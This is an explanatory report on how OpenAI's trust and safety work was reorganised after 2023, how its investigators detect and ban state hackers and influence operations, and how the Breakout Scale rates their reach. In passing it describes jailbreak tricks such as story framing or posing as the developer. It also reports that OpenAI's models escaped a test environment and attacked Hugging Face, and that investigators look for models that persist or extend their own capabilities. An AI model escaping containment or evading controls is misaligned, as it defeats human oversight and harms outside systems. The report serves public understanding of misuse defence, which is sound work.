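# OpenAI's trust and safety work after 2023: Safety Systems and the teams that investigate misuse

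## Who took over OpenAI's trust and safety work after 2023

OpenAI began selling access to its language models in 2020, when outside developers could first build GPT-3 into their products. In November 2022 it released ChatGPT, which let the public use a model directly. Some customers wanted to use the models for spam, scams, harassment or propaganda, and OpenAI needed people to stop them. This work, which internet companies call trust and safety, consists of writing rules for a product's use, finding breaches and acting on them. Misuse here means use of a model by a person or group in breach of OpenAI's usage policies. A model that deceives its user without anyone asking it to is a separate problem, although OpenAI has sometimes assigned both to the same staff.

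Dave Willner led OpenAI's trust and safety team until the summer of 2023. He took the job in February 2022 after working at Facebook and Airbnb, NDTV reported. In the GPT-3 years, much of the work was vetting applications, which developers had to describe to OpenAI's staff for approval before launch. By the time of GPT-4, in early 2023, the work had broadened. Willner and Todor Markov, an applied safety researcher, discussed it on a podcast of the Integrity Institute, a professional body for trust and safety workers. In the Integrity Institute's *What Does the Trust & Safety Team at OpenAI do?*, its co-founder Sahar Massachi recounts that one of the humbler tasks was moderating the image generator DALL-E on launch day so that it would not produce nudity. Massachi also concluded that it was better to think of the problem as people who behave badly and change their methods when blocked than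 as bad text.

### Willner's exit and the missing successor

Willner announced his departure on 21 July 2023, citing the strain on his family life, and offered to stay on as an adviser. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, ran the team in the interim. OpenAI told the press it wanted a "technically-skilled lead" to design and build systems for safe use, according to The Verge's *OpenAI loses its trust and safety leader*. That description seems to fit an engineer better than a policy writer.

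OpenAI never named a new head of trust and safety. In December 2023, Woo and Palazzolo reported in The Information (*OpenAI Overhauls Content Moderation Efforts as Elections Loom*) that the company appeared to have quietly abandoned the search in the weeks after Sam Altman returned as chief executive. The board had briefly dismissed him in November.

Second-hand summaries of their article made stronger claims. A one-line digest, *After Dave Willner's July exit from OpenAI* (2023), reported that OpenAI broke up a team whose vetting some developers found slow. The Verge's summary, *OpenAI split its trust and safety team*, reported that the company replaced the division with three others: Safety Systems, Superalignment and Preparedness.

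The claim that three teams took over the work is hard to reconcile with the dates or with what the teams did. OpenAI announced Superalignment on 5 July 2023, about two weeks before Willner left. It was a research group on how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and it was never in charge of moderating ChatGPT. OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024, according to The Verge's *OpenAI researcher resigns, claiming safety has taken 'a backseat to shiny products'*, and nothing suggests that any trust and safety duties had to be reassigned then. OpenAI created Preparedness in October 2023 to test models before release for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

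Of the three teams, only Safety Systems could plausibly have taken over the trust and safety work. *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*, a newsletter article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the team's job as reducing the risks of models already in use, for instance by protecting users' privacy. The team was at work well before December. In August 2023, less than a month after Willner left, The Verge quoted Lilian Weng as OpenAI's "head of safety systems" in a story about moderation. OpenAI was by then using GPT-4 to refine its content policies, label content and make moderation decisions, and Weng recommended the method to others who ran trust and safety operations.

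So the reorganisation was probably a gradual transfer that was already under way in the summer, before reporters noticed it in December. OpenAI has never made public how many people had worked for Willner or where each of them went. Weng's description of Safety Systems makes it fairly clear that the team did not take over all of the trust and safety work.

### The safety stack

Weng had been a researcher at OpenAI for years, at first in robotics. After GPT-4 launched in March 2023, the company asked her to rethink its safety work and bring it together in one team, Safety Systems. By November 2024, when she described the team in a farewell letter, it had more than 80 people, including scientists, engineers and policy experts. She wrote that the team owned the "safety stack". Engineers use "stack" to mean a set of layers that each do part of a job, so that one layer can fail without the whole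 system failing.

Some of the layers change the model before anyone uses it. The most basic is teaching it when to refuse. Staff write a policy for how the model should handle sensitive requests, and training rewards answers that follow it. One technique is the rule-based reward, in which a grader checks each answer against written rules and the resulting score steers the training. TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* lists this technique among the projects of Weng's successor. Training can make a model refuse too little, so that it helps a poisoner, or too much, so that it turns away a nurse with a question about overdoses. Weng wrote of looking for a balance between safety and usefulness.

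A model's refusals are useful only if they withstand jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick the model into doing what it was trained to refuse, for example by wrapping the request in a short story or posing as the developer. Each new model needed to resist these tricks better than the last. Weng singled out o1, a 2024 model that reasons at length before answering, as the most resistant to date.

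OpenAI uses evaluations to check whether any of this has worked. Before a launch, staff run large sets of prompts through the model and count the forbidden answers. Testers also attack the model by hand, which is called red-teaming. OpenAI publishes many of the results in a system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model.

The remaining layers deal with traffic once the product is live. A separate moderation model scores text and images for categories such as hate, self-harm or violence, and OpenAI also lets developers use it for free. Classifiers work in the same way for particular harms, and some run while the main model is still answering, so that a filter can cut the answer off. Logging lets staff look back at what an account has done and gives engineers most of the real examples they need to improve the classifiers. The last item was a new rapid-response system for problems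 that are discovered after launch and cannot wait for the next round of training.

These layers cover much of a trust and safety team's work, at a scale that human reviewers could never manage. But they act on requests and answers, and a good part of trust and safety is about people. Someone who runs a scam from forty accounts may never send a message that a classifier would flag, because each request can be as ordinary as asking for a polite email in good Portuguese. Other teams find out who is behind an account and deal with customers whose accounts the company has just closed, duties that were not on Weng's list.

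### Which team holds which duty in 2026

OpenAI does not publish an organisation chart. Its job advertisements are the best public substitute, though recruiters write them to attract applicants and the department headings change from one advertisement to the next. Together with statements by executives they give roughly this picture:

| Duty | Team | Place in the company |
|---|---|---|
| Model training and filters | Safety Systems | Under the vice-president of research and safety, since July 2026 |
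| Model policy | Model Policy | Inside Safety Systems |
| Investigations | Intelligence and Investigations | Reports to the chief strategy officer, by his own account |
| Account enforcement | User Safety & Risk Operations; Account & Platform Integrity | "Trust & Safety" in recent advertisements; executive in charge not public |
| Security threat intelligence | Threat Intelligence | Security |

Safety Systems still does what Weng described. One of its groups looks for new ways to catch both misuse and misbehaviour by the models, according to OpenAI's *Researcher, Safety Oversight*. Model Policy decides what counts as a safe answer on subjects such as catastrophic risk, mental health and the safety of teenagers. OpenAI advertises a post there as embedded in the research teams, with a direct influence on training. It is less clear who writes the usage policies, which set rules for customers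 rather than for the model. OpenAI mentions a Product Policy team in one advertisement but does not say where it sits in the company.

Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety and security committee of OpenAI's board, divided the safety teams a little differently when he testified in 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. He named model policy as a separate group, alongside safety systems, preparedness, alignment and "other teams" for investigations. His total of about 200, reported from the trial in The Verge's *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*, cannot be compared with Weng's 80 to measure growth, because he counted several teams that she did not.

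OpenAI still uses the name "trust and safety", although the post that Willner held no longer exists. OpenAI's job advertisement *Senior Operations Analyst, User Safety & Risk Operations* lists Trust & Safety as the department and describes the team's work as turning user reports and other signals into decisions. Another advertisement, OpenAI's *Operations Enablement Program Manager, User Safety & Risk Operations*, adds handling sensitive incoming cases and building detection and enforcement systems. OpenAI's *Fraud & Risk Analyst* also places Account & Platform Integrity, which handles fraud, impersonation and threats to accounts, under Trust & Safety.

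However, the heading may not mean much. OpenAI's *Strategy & Operations, User Safety & Risk Operations* (2025) placed User Safety & Risk Operations under "Go To Market", the commercial side of the company, in November 2025. OpenAI's *User Safety & Risk Operations Analyst, Global Response*, for a similar job in Dublin, places the work within the Support organisation. The team may have moved, or recruiters may have relabelled it. Either way, ordinary enforcement seems to have stayed close to customer service and some distance from the researchers who train the models.

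Intelligence and Investigations handles cases that routine enforcement can't. OpenAI's *Technical Abuse Investigator* describes the team's task as detecting, investigating and disrupting misuse, "particularly critical or novel harms". The team's work overlaps with enforcement. OpenAI's *Child Safety Enforcement Specialist* places child safety staff, who both review cases and enforce the rules, in Intelligence and Investigations.

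The work also overlaps with that of the Threat Intelligence team in Security, which defends OpenAI's own systems against intruders and pursues people who use the models for cyber operations, according to OpenAI's *Technical Threat Investigator, Threat Intel Engineering*. It is not publicly known which of the two teams would handle a hacker who uses ChatGPT to write malware.

In September 2026, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that Intelligence and Investigations and the legal department both report to him (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). He was responding to allegations that the head of global affairs was involved in the investigators' decisions. Kwon is an interested party, but his statement is specific and on the record, and it is the only direct statement by an executive about the investigators' reporting line that has come to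 light.

There is much less evidence for 2024. The team existed, since Bond quotes Tim Marple, who worked on investigations at OpenAI that year. In a January post on preparing for that year's elections, OpenAI listed threat intelligence alongside safety systems, legal, engineering and policy. This suggests that the company already considered its investigators separate from Weng's group, although a list of contributors to a project is weak evidence of who managed whom. It is not known whether the investigators then reported to Kwon, Murati or the head of security, or when Kwon took them over.

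### From Weng to an interim head

Weng left in November 2024 and later joined Thinking Machines Lab, the start-up Murati founded after leaving OpenAI. Johannes Heidecke, who had joined the company in 2021 as a safety analyst, took over Safety Systems.

A year later Heidecke lost a senior member of his staff, Andrea Vallone, who ran Model Policy and had helped shape how ChatGPT responds to users in a mental health crisis. WIRED's *A Research Leader Behind ChatGPT's Mental Health Work Is Leaving OpenAI* reported that she would leave at the end of 2025. Her team answered directly to Heidecke while OpenAI looked for a replacement.

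Heidecke was replaced in July 2026. In a memo obtained by the WIRED reporter Maxwell Zeff, Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese. Glaese, who had been vice-president of research and head of alignment, became vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams before, became interim head of safety systems under her. Joshua Achiam, the company's chief futurist and former head of mission alignment, announced his departure the same week. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that Sandhini Agarwal, another former leader of safety teams, also left that month.

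In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and divided the team's subjects, including biology and cybersecurity, among senior staff in existing teams. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run Preparedness since February, moved to work on AI systems that improve themselves. On 18 August OpenAI denied that it had disbanded the team. Its spokesperson told TNW that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026).

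The two accounts agree about who does the work but differ over whether those people should still be called a team. TNW's article raises the practical concern that no single team now has a complete view. According to the spokesperson, however, all the specialists report to one person, Jain.

The same spokesperson called Jain "our head of safety", without the word "interim". In July OpenAI was looking for a permanent successor to Heidecke. It does not seem to have announced one by early December 2026, and it is unclear whether Jain now holds the post permanently or the spokesperson was speaking loosely.

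### Safety inside research

Chen explained the merger in the memo by saying that OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them closer together, which left it with "bigger coordination challenges around safety" than it had ever had. He added in a statement to Zeff that safety work needed an earlier and more direct part in decisions about models and launches.

This makes sense because teaching a model when to refuse and hardening it against jailbreaks are both kinds of training. A safety team that first sees a model a few weeks before launch can add filters or ask for a delay, but it is too late to change what went into the model. This matters more when the cycle is shorter. The argument is much weaker for systems that monitor live traffic, and it doesn't address what happens when the safety staff want to wait and the research staff don't.

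Critics argue that a safety team inside research has less independence and less leverage to delay or block a product, according to TNW. A newsletter essay, *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, points out that the safety teams report to Glaese, who reports to Chen. Chen is also responsible for the research programme whose growing speed he described in the memo, so a request from the safety teams for more time goes to an executive with strong reasons to refuse it.

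It is harder to say how much leverage the merger removed. The board's safety and security committee has had formal authority to hold back a release since September 2024, and the merger did not change that. Heidecke could lose only the informal influence of having his own voice among the senior executives, and it is unclear how much of that he ever had. By TNW's count, this was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research lead.

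David Robinson's resignation in October 2026 is also relevant, but it does not clearly support the critics. Robinson had led transparency work on the safety team, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026), and was responsible for the safety reports on 12 launches. He wrote in The Atlantic that AI companies were not "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI rushed from one launch to the next with too little room for care. But he blamed the culture more than any missing rule, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), and nearly all of his three and a half years at OpenAI came before the merger. If the pace was already too fast when the head of Safety Systems did not report to Glaese, the new reporting line cannot be the main cause, though it could still make the pace harder to resist.

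OpenAI has shown since July that it can still slow development. During a test that summer, its models escaped their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In early August, the company slowed work on its next model after finding that the model's cyber abilities had reached the "critical" level. This is the highest level in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for testing models for severe risks before release. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the company had announced a pause and new security rules after the hack.

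This counts against the critics' strongest claim, that a merged safety team could stop nothing. But it was an easy test. OpenAI has not said who made the August decision, and it hardly needed an independent safety team to argue for a pause after its own models had broken into another company's systems. A better test would be a launch that the safety staff wanted to delay and Chen wanted to ship, with no scandal in the news. No such case has become public since the merger.

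## How misuse is found, investigated and stopped

OpenAI uses filters to check requests and has a team, Intelligence and Investigations, that investigates the people who send them. Investigators start with a lead, then work out which accounts belong together, who owns them and what the owners want. The team can close the accounts, watch for the same people coming back, and tell other companies and OpenAI's engineers what it learned.

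### Where leads come from

OpenAI's own systems produce some of the leads. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, last updated in May 2026, lists classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file with the digital fingerprints of known forbidden material. Users and outsiders can also report content, and staff may review what the systems flag. A very sensitive filter catches more abuse but gives reviewers too many false alarms. Some abuse gets through at any setting, so OpenAI also wants its investigators to search usage data for it.

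The signals that investigators search for stop working over time. Ben Nimmo, the team's principal investigator, who used to track influence operations at Meta, gave examples in OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2025), a recorded talk. In late 2023, searching for the phrase "as an AI language model" was an excellent way to find fake accounts on social media. Then the phrase became an internet joke, and investigators could no longer rely on it. Some operators have since learned to delete em-dashes, which many readers take as a mark of AI writing, but they often put nothing in their place, and the resulting garbled sentences expose them.

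Other leads come from outside OpenAI. A tip from Meta led investigators to an account, probably Russian, that wrote articles about African politics, including one proposing Angola's president for the Nobel Peace Prize. Scammers who text long lists of phone numbers have also messaged OpenAI's investigators by chance. Other companies can only pass on tips about misuse they already know how to look for, as in OpenAI's first public case with Microsoft.

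### The five groups of February 2024

On 14 February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that they had acted against five state-affiliated hacking groups. Microsoft was tracking more than 300 threat actors, meaning people or groups that investigators follow for repeated or organised abuse, and knew much of the infrastructure they used. According to Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024), its analysts collected data on activity from that infrastructure and shared it with OpenAI, which could then look for misuse of its platform. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) reports that the company closed the accounts it identified.

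Several of the groups wanted help with phishing, which means sending deceptive messages to get information or access from the recipient. The two companies described the groups' use of the models as follows:

| Group | Affiliation | Use of the models |
|---|---|---|
| Forest Blizzard | Russian military intelligence | Research on satellite communications and radar imaging; basic scripts |
| Emerald Sleet | North Korea | Finding defence experts; drafting phishing emails; studying known software flaws; basic scripts |
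| Crimson Sandstorm | Iran, with a suspected link to the Revolutionary Guards | Phishing emails, including one aimed at prominent feminists; web and app code; ways for malware to escape detection |
| Charcoal Typhoon | China | Research on companies and security tools; debugging; material for phishing |
| Salmon Typhoon | China | Translating technical papers; looking up intelligence agencies; coding help; ways to hide processes on a computer |

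OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave attackers only "limited, incremental capabilities" beyond those of public tools without AI. Outside security experts who tested the model for OpenAI had reached a similar conclusion. Microsoft had seen no particularly novel technique and no significant attack using the closely monitored models. It likened Salmon Typhoon's questions to search engine use and noted that the model had declined to help the group with code that looked malicious.

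The conclusion fits what the groups asked for. But Microsoft found them through infrastructure it already knew, and a more careful group might have signed up from infrastructure it didn't know. The finding also concerned the models of early 2024, so it doesn't apply to the model whose cyber abilities led OpenAI to slow its work in August 2026.

### Linking accounts and judging intent

Without a partner's list of known hackers, investigators have to group accounts by how their users behave. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes a set of accounts whose users wrote in Chinese, worked during mainland Chinese office hours and seemed to type their requests by hand. They were debugging and promoting a tool for monitoring social media. They said the tool sent reports about protests in the West to the Chinese security services, but OpenAI could not verify this.

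The hours when users are active and the language they write in are weak evidence. OpenAI does not allow access from China, so anyone there who wants to use ChatGPT needs a VPN, a service that hides the user's location. An office worker in Shanghai with a VPN would therefore match most of this profile. The rest of the evidence has to come from what the users asked for and any trace of the results elsewhere.

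Investigators can sometimes match text a user generated to posts on social media. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user who had the model write seven tweets from a single prompt. Investigators found six of them on six different X accounts. It is hard to think of an innocent explanation, but OpenAI could not confirm how the texts got from the user to those accounts.

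Other overlaps are too weak to prove a connection. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) mentions an X account that had shared the same images of the Philippine president as an earlier Chinese operation. OpenAI judged that this was not enough to link the account to that operation.

Intent can be harder to establish than a link. Another group of users, probably in China, drafted emails from a supposed Hong Kong consultancy inviting American state officials and policy analysts to give paid advice. They also asked where federal offices were and how to install face-swapping software. OpenAI acknowledged that some of this looked like ordinary recruitment. But the users also used a fake company, flattered their targets, stayed vague about the work and always tried to move the conversation to a video call, much as foreign intelligence services do. OpenAI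 banned the accounts over a "possible intention", without knowing whether anyone had sent the emails. The decision seems reasonable, but an honest, clumsy recruiter could have done several of the same things.

Investigators then attribute the activity, meaning they judge who is behind it. Nimmo warned in his talk against assuming that a government runs every operation that serves its interests. His example was "Stop News", a covert influence operation (an organised attempt to sway opinion while hiding who is behind it). The people involved praised Russia's role in Africa and attacked Ukraine, but they also wrote advertisements for unlicensed online gambling. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) treats the mixture as a sign that a marketing company with several clients was behind the operation.

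Some people work for an influence operation without knowing it. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that Russians set up a fake research centre in Latin America and recruited local staff, who apparently did their research in good faith. If one of them had used ChatGPT at work, investigators could easily have mistaken them for a propagandist.

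### Bans, appeals and returning users

OpenAI can warn a user, restrict an account or close it. Its staff consider the severity of the breach, any earlier ones and what the law requires. Investigators can no longer observe an operation once they ban its accounts, so they may learn more by waiting, but the operation goes on doing harm in the meantime.

People who think OpenAI has made a mistake can appeal by email or through the Support team, and the company promises to reverse its action if the appeal succeeds. But OpenAI says only that it "may" notify users and explain its reasons. Withholding the reasons can be justified, since a scammer who knows which signal exposed him will avoid it next time, but it also leaves an innocent user guessing what to rebut. OpenAI does not promise that a different reviewer will consider the appeal. Its account of the process includes no figures for bans,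 appeals or reversals, so outsiders can't use it to estimate how often the company bans the wrong person.

People banned for misuse often come back. OpenAI first reported on the Stop News operation in October 2024 and a year later announced that it had banned the operators again. By then they were making fewer images with OpenAI's models. They used ChatGPT to write video scripts and, in some cases, prompts for another company's video generator. OpenAI could not identify the generator.

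Nimmo described an operation that OpenAI's ban in mid-2024 interrupted but did not end. The operators apparently tried to return a couple of times, and then their social media accounts went silent for about ten weeks. When the accounts started posting again, the text no longer came from OpenAI's models. Some months later Anthropic, a rival AI company, reported that it had caught and banned the same operation. Nimmo did not know where it had gone after that.

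### Sharing what investigators learn

AI companies can often see a user's drafts, plans and faulty code, but not what happens to them once the user copies them elsewhere. Social media companies see what gets posted but not how it was prepared, so both have a reason to share information. After banning accounts that wrote messages for a romance scam, OpenAI passed its findings to other companies, and Meta traced the activity to a newly established scam compound in Cambodia. OpenAI also banned accounts linked to another suspected Cambodian scam after a lead from Meta.

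The clearest benefit came from a smaller case, in which investigators noticed that users with possible North Korean links were debugging code that contained unknown web addresses for program files. The investigators submitted the addresses to an online scanning service. Several security vendors' products now detect the files, which protects people who may never have used ChatGPT.

Publishing a case lets outsiders check it. VIGINUM, a French government agency that studies foreign digital interference, helped show that Stop News had probably invented its partnerships with British websites, and OpenAI lowered its estimate of the operation's reach. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned Russian accounts promoting the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" based in Israel (*Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*, 2026). Reporting on the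 case in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) found researchers who said their affiliation with the institute was false.

The operators can also read the reports. VIGINUM observed that Stop News used far fewer AI-generated images after Meta and OpenAI wrote about it. Exposure may have hurt the operation, or its staff may have dropped a habit that made them easy to recognise.

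Nimmo says the lessons from investigations go to the OpenAI staff who build detection systems and train the models. OpenAI expects investigators to turn one-off discoveries into signals that work at scale, and policy teams use the same cases. The danger is that a rule will match too many people. For example, several propagandists asked ChatGPT to leave out em-dashes, but many students and copywriters presumably make the same request.

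### A team of specialists

The Intelligence and Investigations team had that name by February 2024, when OpenAI listed it alongside the Safety, Security and Integrity teams in its post about the five hacking groups. OpenAI now recruits for the team by subject. *Abuse Investigator (National Security)* (2026) asks for at least ten years' experience tracking threat actors and the ability to hold a government security clearance. Ideally, the candidate also speaks Chinese, Arabic, Farsi or Hindi. The work includes internet research, which investigators need to match a ChatGPT user's text with a post on another site.

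OpenAI looks for a different kind of investigator for cases involving violence. Its job listing *Abuse Investigator* covers violent attacks and terrorism, especially urgent threats to life. OpenAI asks for at least twelve years' experience and would accept a background in policing, psychology or social work. The investigator joins an on-call rota and has to brief senior leaders quickly.

OpenAI's *Abuse Investigator (AI Self-Improvement Risk)* describes a job that broadens the idea of misuse, because the misbehaviour under investigation may be the model's own. The investigator looks for models that work around obstacles, persist when they should stop or extend their own capabilities, including in ways nobody intended. This work overlaps with that of Safety Systems, which also looks for misbehaviour by models.

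A group called Strategic Intelligence & Analysis forecasts abuse and geopolitical risks so that product teams can prepare. OpenAI's *Technical Intelligence Analyst* describes a job in that group building dashboards and tools that find rare patterns in data. None of these advertisements mentions chemical or biological weapons, although OpenAI treats them as a severe risk, so it is unclear which investigators would handle someone suspected of trying to make them. The advertisements show what skills OpenAI wants, but not how many people it has hired for the team.

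The Threat Intelligence team in the Security department uses similar methods but has a narrower focus. OpenAI wants the team to study every part of capable hackers' operations, including their infrastructure and techniques. It would not normally investigate romance scams or propaganda campaigns.

### The "Cyber Special Operations" case

In mid-October 2025 a ChatGPT user asked for help with a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who had criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia and who later became prime minister. The six-part plan included posing as foreign residents to email complaints to Japanese politicians and stirring up anger over American tariffs. The model refused. At the end of the month the user asked it to polish a status report covering five of the six parts, suggesting that the operation had gone ahead without ChatGPT.

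The user, whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement, had the model edit a series of such reports, and investigators learned about a large organisation from these requests. The reports described "cyber special operations" against dissidents and foreign critics, with 300 operators in the user's province and similar teams in others. Over time the user referred to more than 100 tactics, such as flooding conversations with irrelevant posts or filing false complaints to get a dissident's account suspended.

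Investigators then looked outside ChatGPT for signs that any of it was true. The status report on Takaichi named a hashtag that translates roughly as "right-wing symbiont". They found the hashtag on X, Blogspot and Pixiv, a Japanese art-sharing site, in posts starting in late October, alongside memes on themes from the plan. Many of the accounts were created in the same weeks. This is strong evidence because the phrase is rare and the user had set out the themes before the posts appeared.

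A search of Bluesky, another social network, also supported the reports. The user claimed that teams had created fake accounts there in the names of leading dissidents. Investigators found five accounts impersonating Hui Bo, a target of the operation, all created on the same day in December 2024.

Some of the other matches are less convincing because a user could have picked up the details from published reports. One prompt described a website called the "pro-Japan exhibition hall" that exposed personal details of more than 20 dissidents. In May 2024, OpenAI had already publicly tied a site with that name in its logo to Spamouflage, a long-running Chinese operation that Meta attributes to people associated with Chinese law enforcement. Another prompt described a fake obituary and gravestone photographs for Jie Lijian, a living dissident, but Voice of America had reported on the hoax in 2023.

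OpenAI did not explain how it knew that the user was associated with the police, apart from what the prompts contained. The posts it found did not seem to come from its models, so investigators could not match them word for word with the account's output. Officials who report to superiors have a reason to exaggerate, but this user admitted in one update that fewer than 150 of more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms had drawn over 300 shares or comments.

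Other claims depend on evidence OpenAI does not have. X had indeed restricted Hui Bo's account by late November 2025, but only X could establish whether false complaints were the cause. The user also wrote that operators had posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident, apparently in the United States, and had forged documents from a US county court to get content taken down. OpenAI could not prove or disprove either claim.

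## How the public threat reports judge influence operations

After OpenAI bans the people behind a covert influence operation, it assesses whether the operation reached an audience. Its public threat reports usually give this assessment as a number from one to six on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo devised in 2020, before he joined OpenAI.

### The Breakout Scale

Researchers who expose an influence operation rarely know what its operators wanted and can hardly ever measure whether it changed anyone's mind. In *The Breakout Scale*, Nimmo proposed instead measuring how far the material travels from the accounts that planted it, which researchers can observe as soon as a post goes up.

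| Category | How far the operation has spread |
|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform |
| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms |
| Four | Beyond social media, into the mainstream media |
| Five | Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it |
| Six | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence |

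A community here is roughly a group of people who already talk to each other, such as a party's supporters or the fans of a band.

An operation gets a higher rating when people outside it pick up its material. Posting more doesn't raise the rating, and even a large number of views may not, whereas a single newspaper article can. In October 2025 OpenAI gave only Category Two to "Nine-emdash Line", an operation from China that had posted many comments on several platforms, because often the only replies came from its own accounts. The YouTube channel of Stop News, the Russian operation whose staff also advertised gambling, had about 255,000 views, but OpenAI (2025) found no sign that anyone had re-shared the videos or that the media had cited them.

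The top category is a little odd because it mixes reach with danger. As Nimmo's summary is worded, a call for violence that nobody reads would rank above a widely reported false story.

The scale also doesn't measure whether people believe an operation's claims. Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* presents this as an advantage, since analysts can rate an operation without measuring how its targets' behaviour changed. This makes the scale practical, but a high rating means only that a story spread. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2026) adds that the scale suits operations that try to go viral but has proved limited for others. For example, in the Chinese "cyber special operations" that OpenAI described in February 2026, an official could succeed without any audience by getting a dissident's account suspended with false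 complaints.

### Five operations in May 2024

OpenAI published its first report on influence operations on 30 May 2024. In OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), the company described five that it had disrupted in the previous three months:

| Operation | Origin | Use of the models | Where the material appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad Grammar | Russia | Debugging a Telegram bot; short political comments in Russian and English | Mainly Telegram |
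| Doppelganger | Russia | Comments in five languages; translating and editing articles; headlines; Facebook posts | X, the humour site 9GAG and the operation's websites |
| Spamouflage | China | Research on social media activity; posts in several Asian languages and English; debugging code | X, Medium, Blogspot and others |
| International Union of Virtual Media | Iran | Writing and translating long articles, headlines and website tags | A website linked to the operation |
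| Zero Zeno | STOIC, a company in Israel | Articles and comments | Instagram, Facebook, X and the operation's websites |

None of the five operations scored above Category 2, which OpenAI explained as activity on several platforms that doesn't spread into authentic communities. The Iranian operation was one of those in Category 2, according to Atlas News' *Threat intelligence report shows ChatGPT use in influence operations* (2024).

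OpenAI gave fairly detailed evidence for its ratings. Doppelganger's posts on 9GAG typically got 5 to 10 upvotes, mostly from accounts that posted the same campaign's material, and between 15 and 200 downvotes. On X, its typical post had around 1,000 shares but no likes or replies, which made OpenAI suspect fake amplification. Some Spamouflage posts seemed to have been viewed only by OpenAI's own investigators. Some operators had published the model's refusal messages by mistake.

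The Record noted at the time that Meta had recently reached a similar conclusion about fake activity on its own platforms. Meta's conclusion is useful support because the company sees how audiences on those platforms react.

Goldstein and DiResta (2024), in *Propagandists are using AI too*, praised OpenAI for putting its assessment of impact up front. They worried that hype about disinformation could itself damage trust in elections by making voters suspect that every post comes from a troll, but they warned against downplaying the threat.

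### Larger totals and a familiar finding

In August 2024 OpenAI banned accounts belonging to an Iranian operation that Microsoft tracks as Storm-2035. The operators used ChatGPT to write long articles for websites that posed as American news outlets, some progressive and some conservative, and short comments for X and Instagram. Their subjects included both candidates in the presidential election, the war in Gaza and Scottish independence. Most of the social media posts drew few or no likes, shares or comments, and OpenAI put the operation at the low end of Category Two.

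By October 2024, OpenAI had disrupted more than 20 operations and deceptive networks that year. It reported in its October update that its models had not given any of them a real breakthrough in building a large audience or writing new malware. Stop News had the highest profile of the operations in the update, and OpenAI rated it Category Three. This initial rating was based largely on British partnerships that Stop News had probably invented.

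Operators have sometimes found better ways to reach an audience. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that a Chinese actor had placed long anti-American articles in mainstream Latin American media, some of them under a Chinese company's byline. OpenAI had not previously seen a Chinese actor do this in the region. The operators had to get newspapers to accept the articles as well as produce them.

OpenAI's threat reports had covered more than 40 networks by October 2025. *OpenAI Tracks Phish, Malware Tooling, And Low-Reach Influence Campaigns* (2025), a summary of that month's findings by the security company Anvilogic, quotes OpenAI's conclusion that it had found "no evidence of new tactics". OpenAI has made similar statements since its first reports, saying that AI helps people do old things faster and with fewer language mistakes.

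OpenAI's total of 40 includes hackers and scammers as well as influence operations. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), for example, has three case studies on hackers and a section on scams, but only two cases that the company labelled as influence operations. In October 2026, OpenAI counted only covert influence operations and found 30 over two and a half years. That number is lower because it leaves out the other cases, so it doesn't show a decline.

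### Data centres and OpenAI's own interests

In June 2026 OpenAI reported on two groups of accounts, probably in China, whose operators used ChatGPT to write about American technology policy. The operators of one campaign, which OpenAI called "Data Center Bandwagon", probably worked for a private company that had Chinese provincial governments as clients. They posed as ordinary Americans and complained that data centres were raising electricity bills, often linking to a real news story about power prices. In the other campaign, "Tech and Tariffs", the operators attacked American tariffs and asked for political cartoons that showed President Trump but never Xi Jinping.

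OpenAI rated "Tech and Tariffs" Category One, for activity on one platform with no evidence of breakout. The report did not rate the data-centre campaign, although some news coverage applied Category One to both. The data-centre campaign's operators had posted on several platforms, which would put it in Category Two as OpenAI usually applies the scale. The category makes little practical difference, because OpenAI concluded that neither campaign had gained much authentic engagement.

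OpenAI has a stake in this debate because it needs data centres to train and run its models. In the same report, it called them "a foundation of US technological leadership". It also linked "Tech and Tariffs" to a set of X accounts that claimed someone had compromised their ChatGPT data, which OpenAI said was entirely false. None of these accounts seemed to have posted text from OpenAI's models, so the link depended on how they interacted with the other accounts on X.

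The company's president, Greg Brockman, is also a major funder of Leading the Future, a political group that supports candidates friendly to the AI industry. The group's non-profit arm, Build American AI, offered the journalist Taylor Lorenz money to promote a message about the dangers of Chinese AI, according to the newsletter Obsolete. Lorenz declined and wrote about the campaign for WIRED in May 2026, a month before OpenAI's report.

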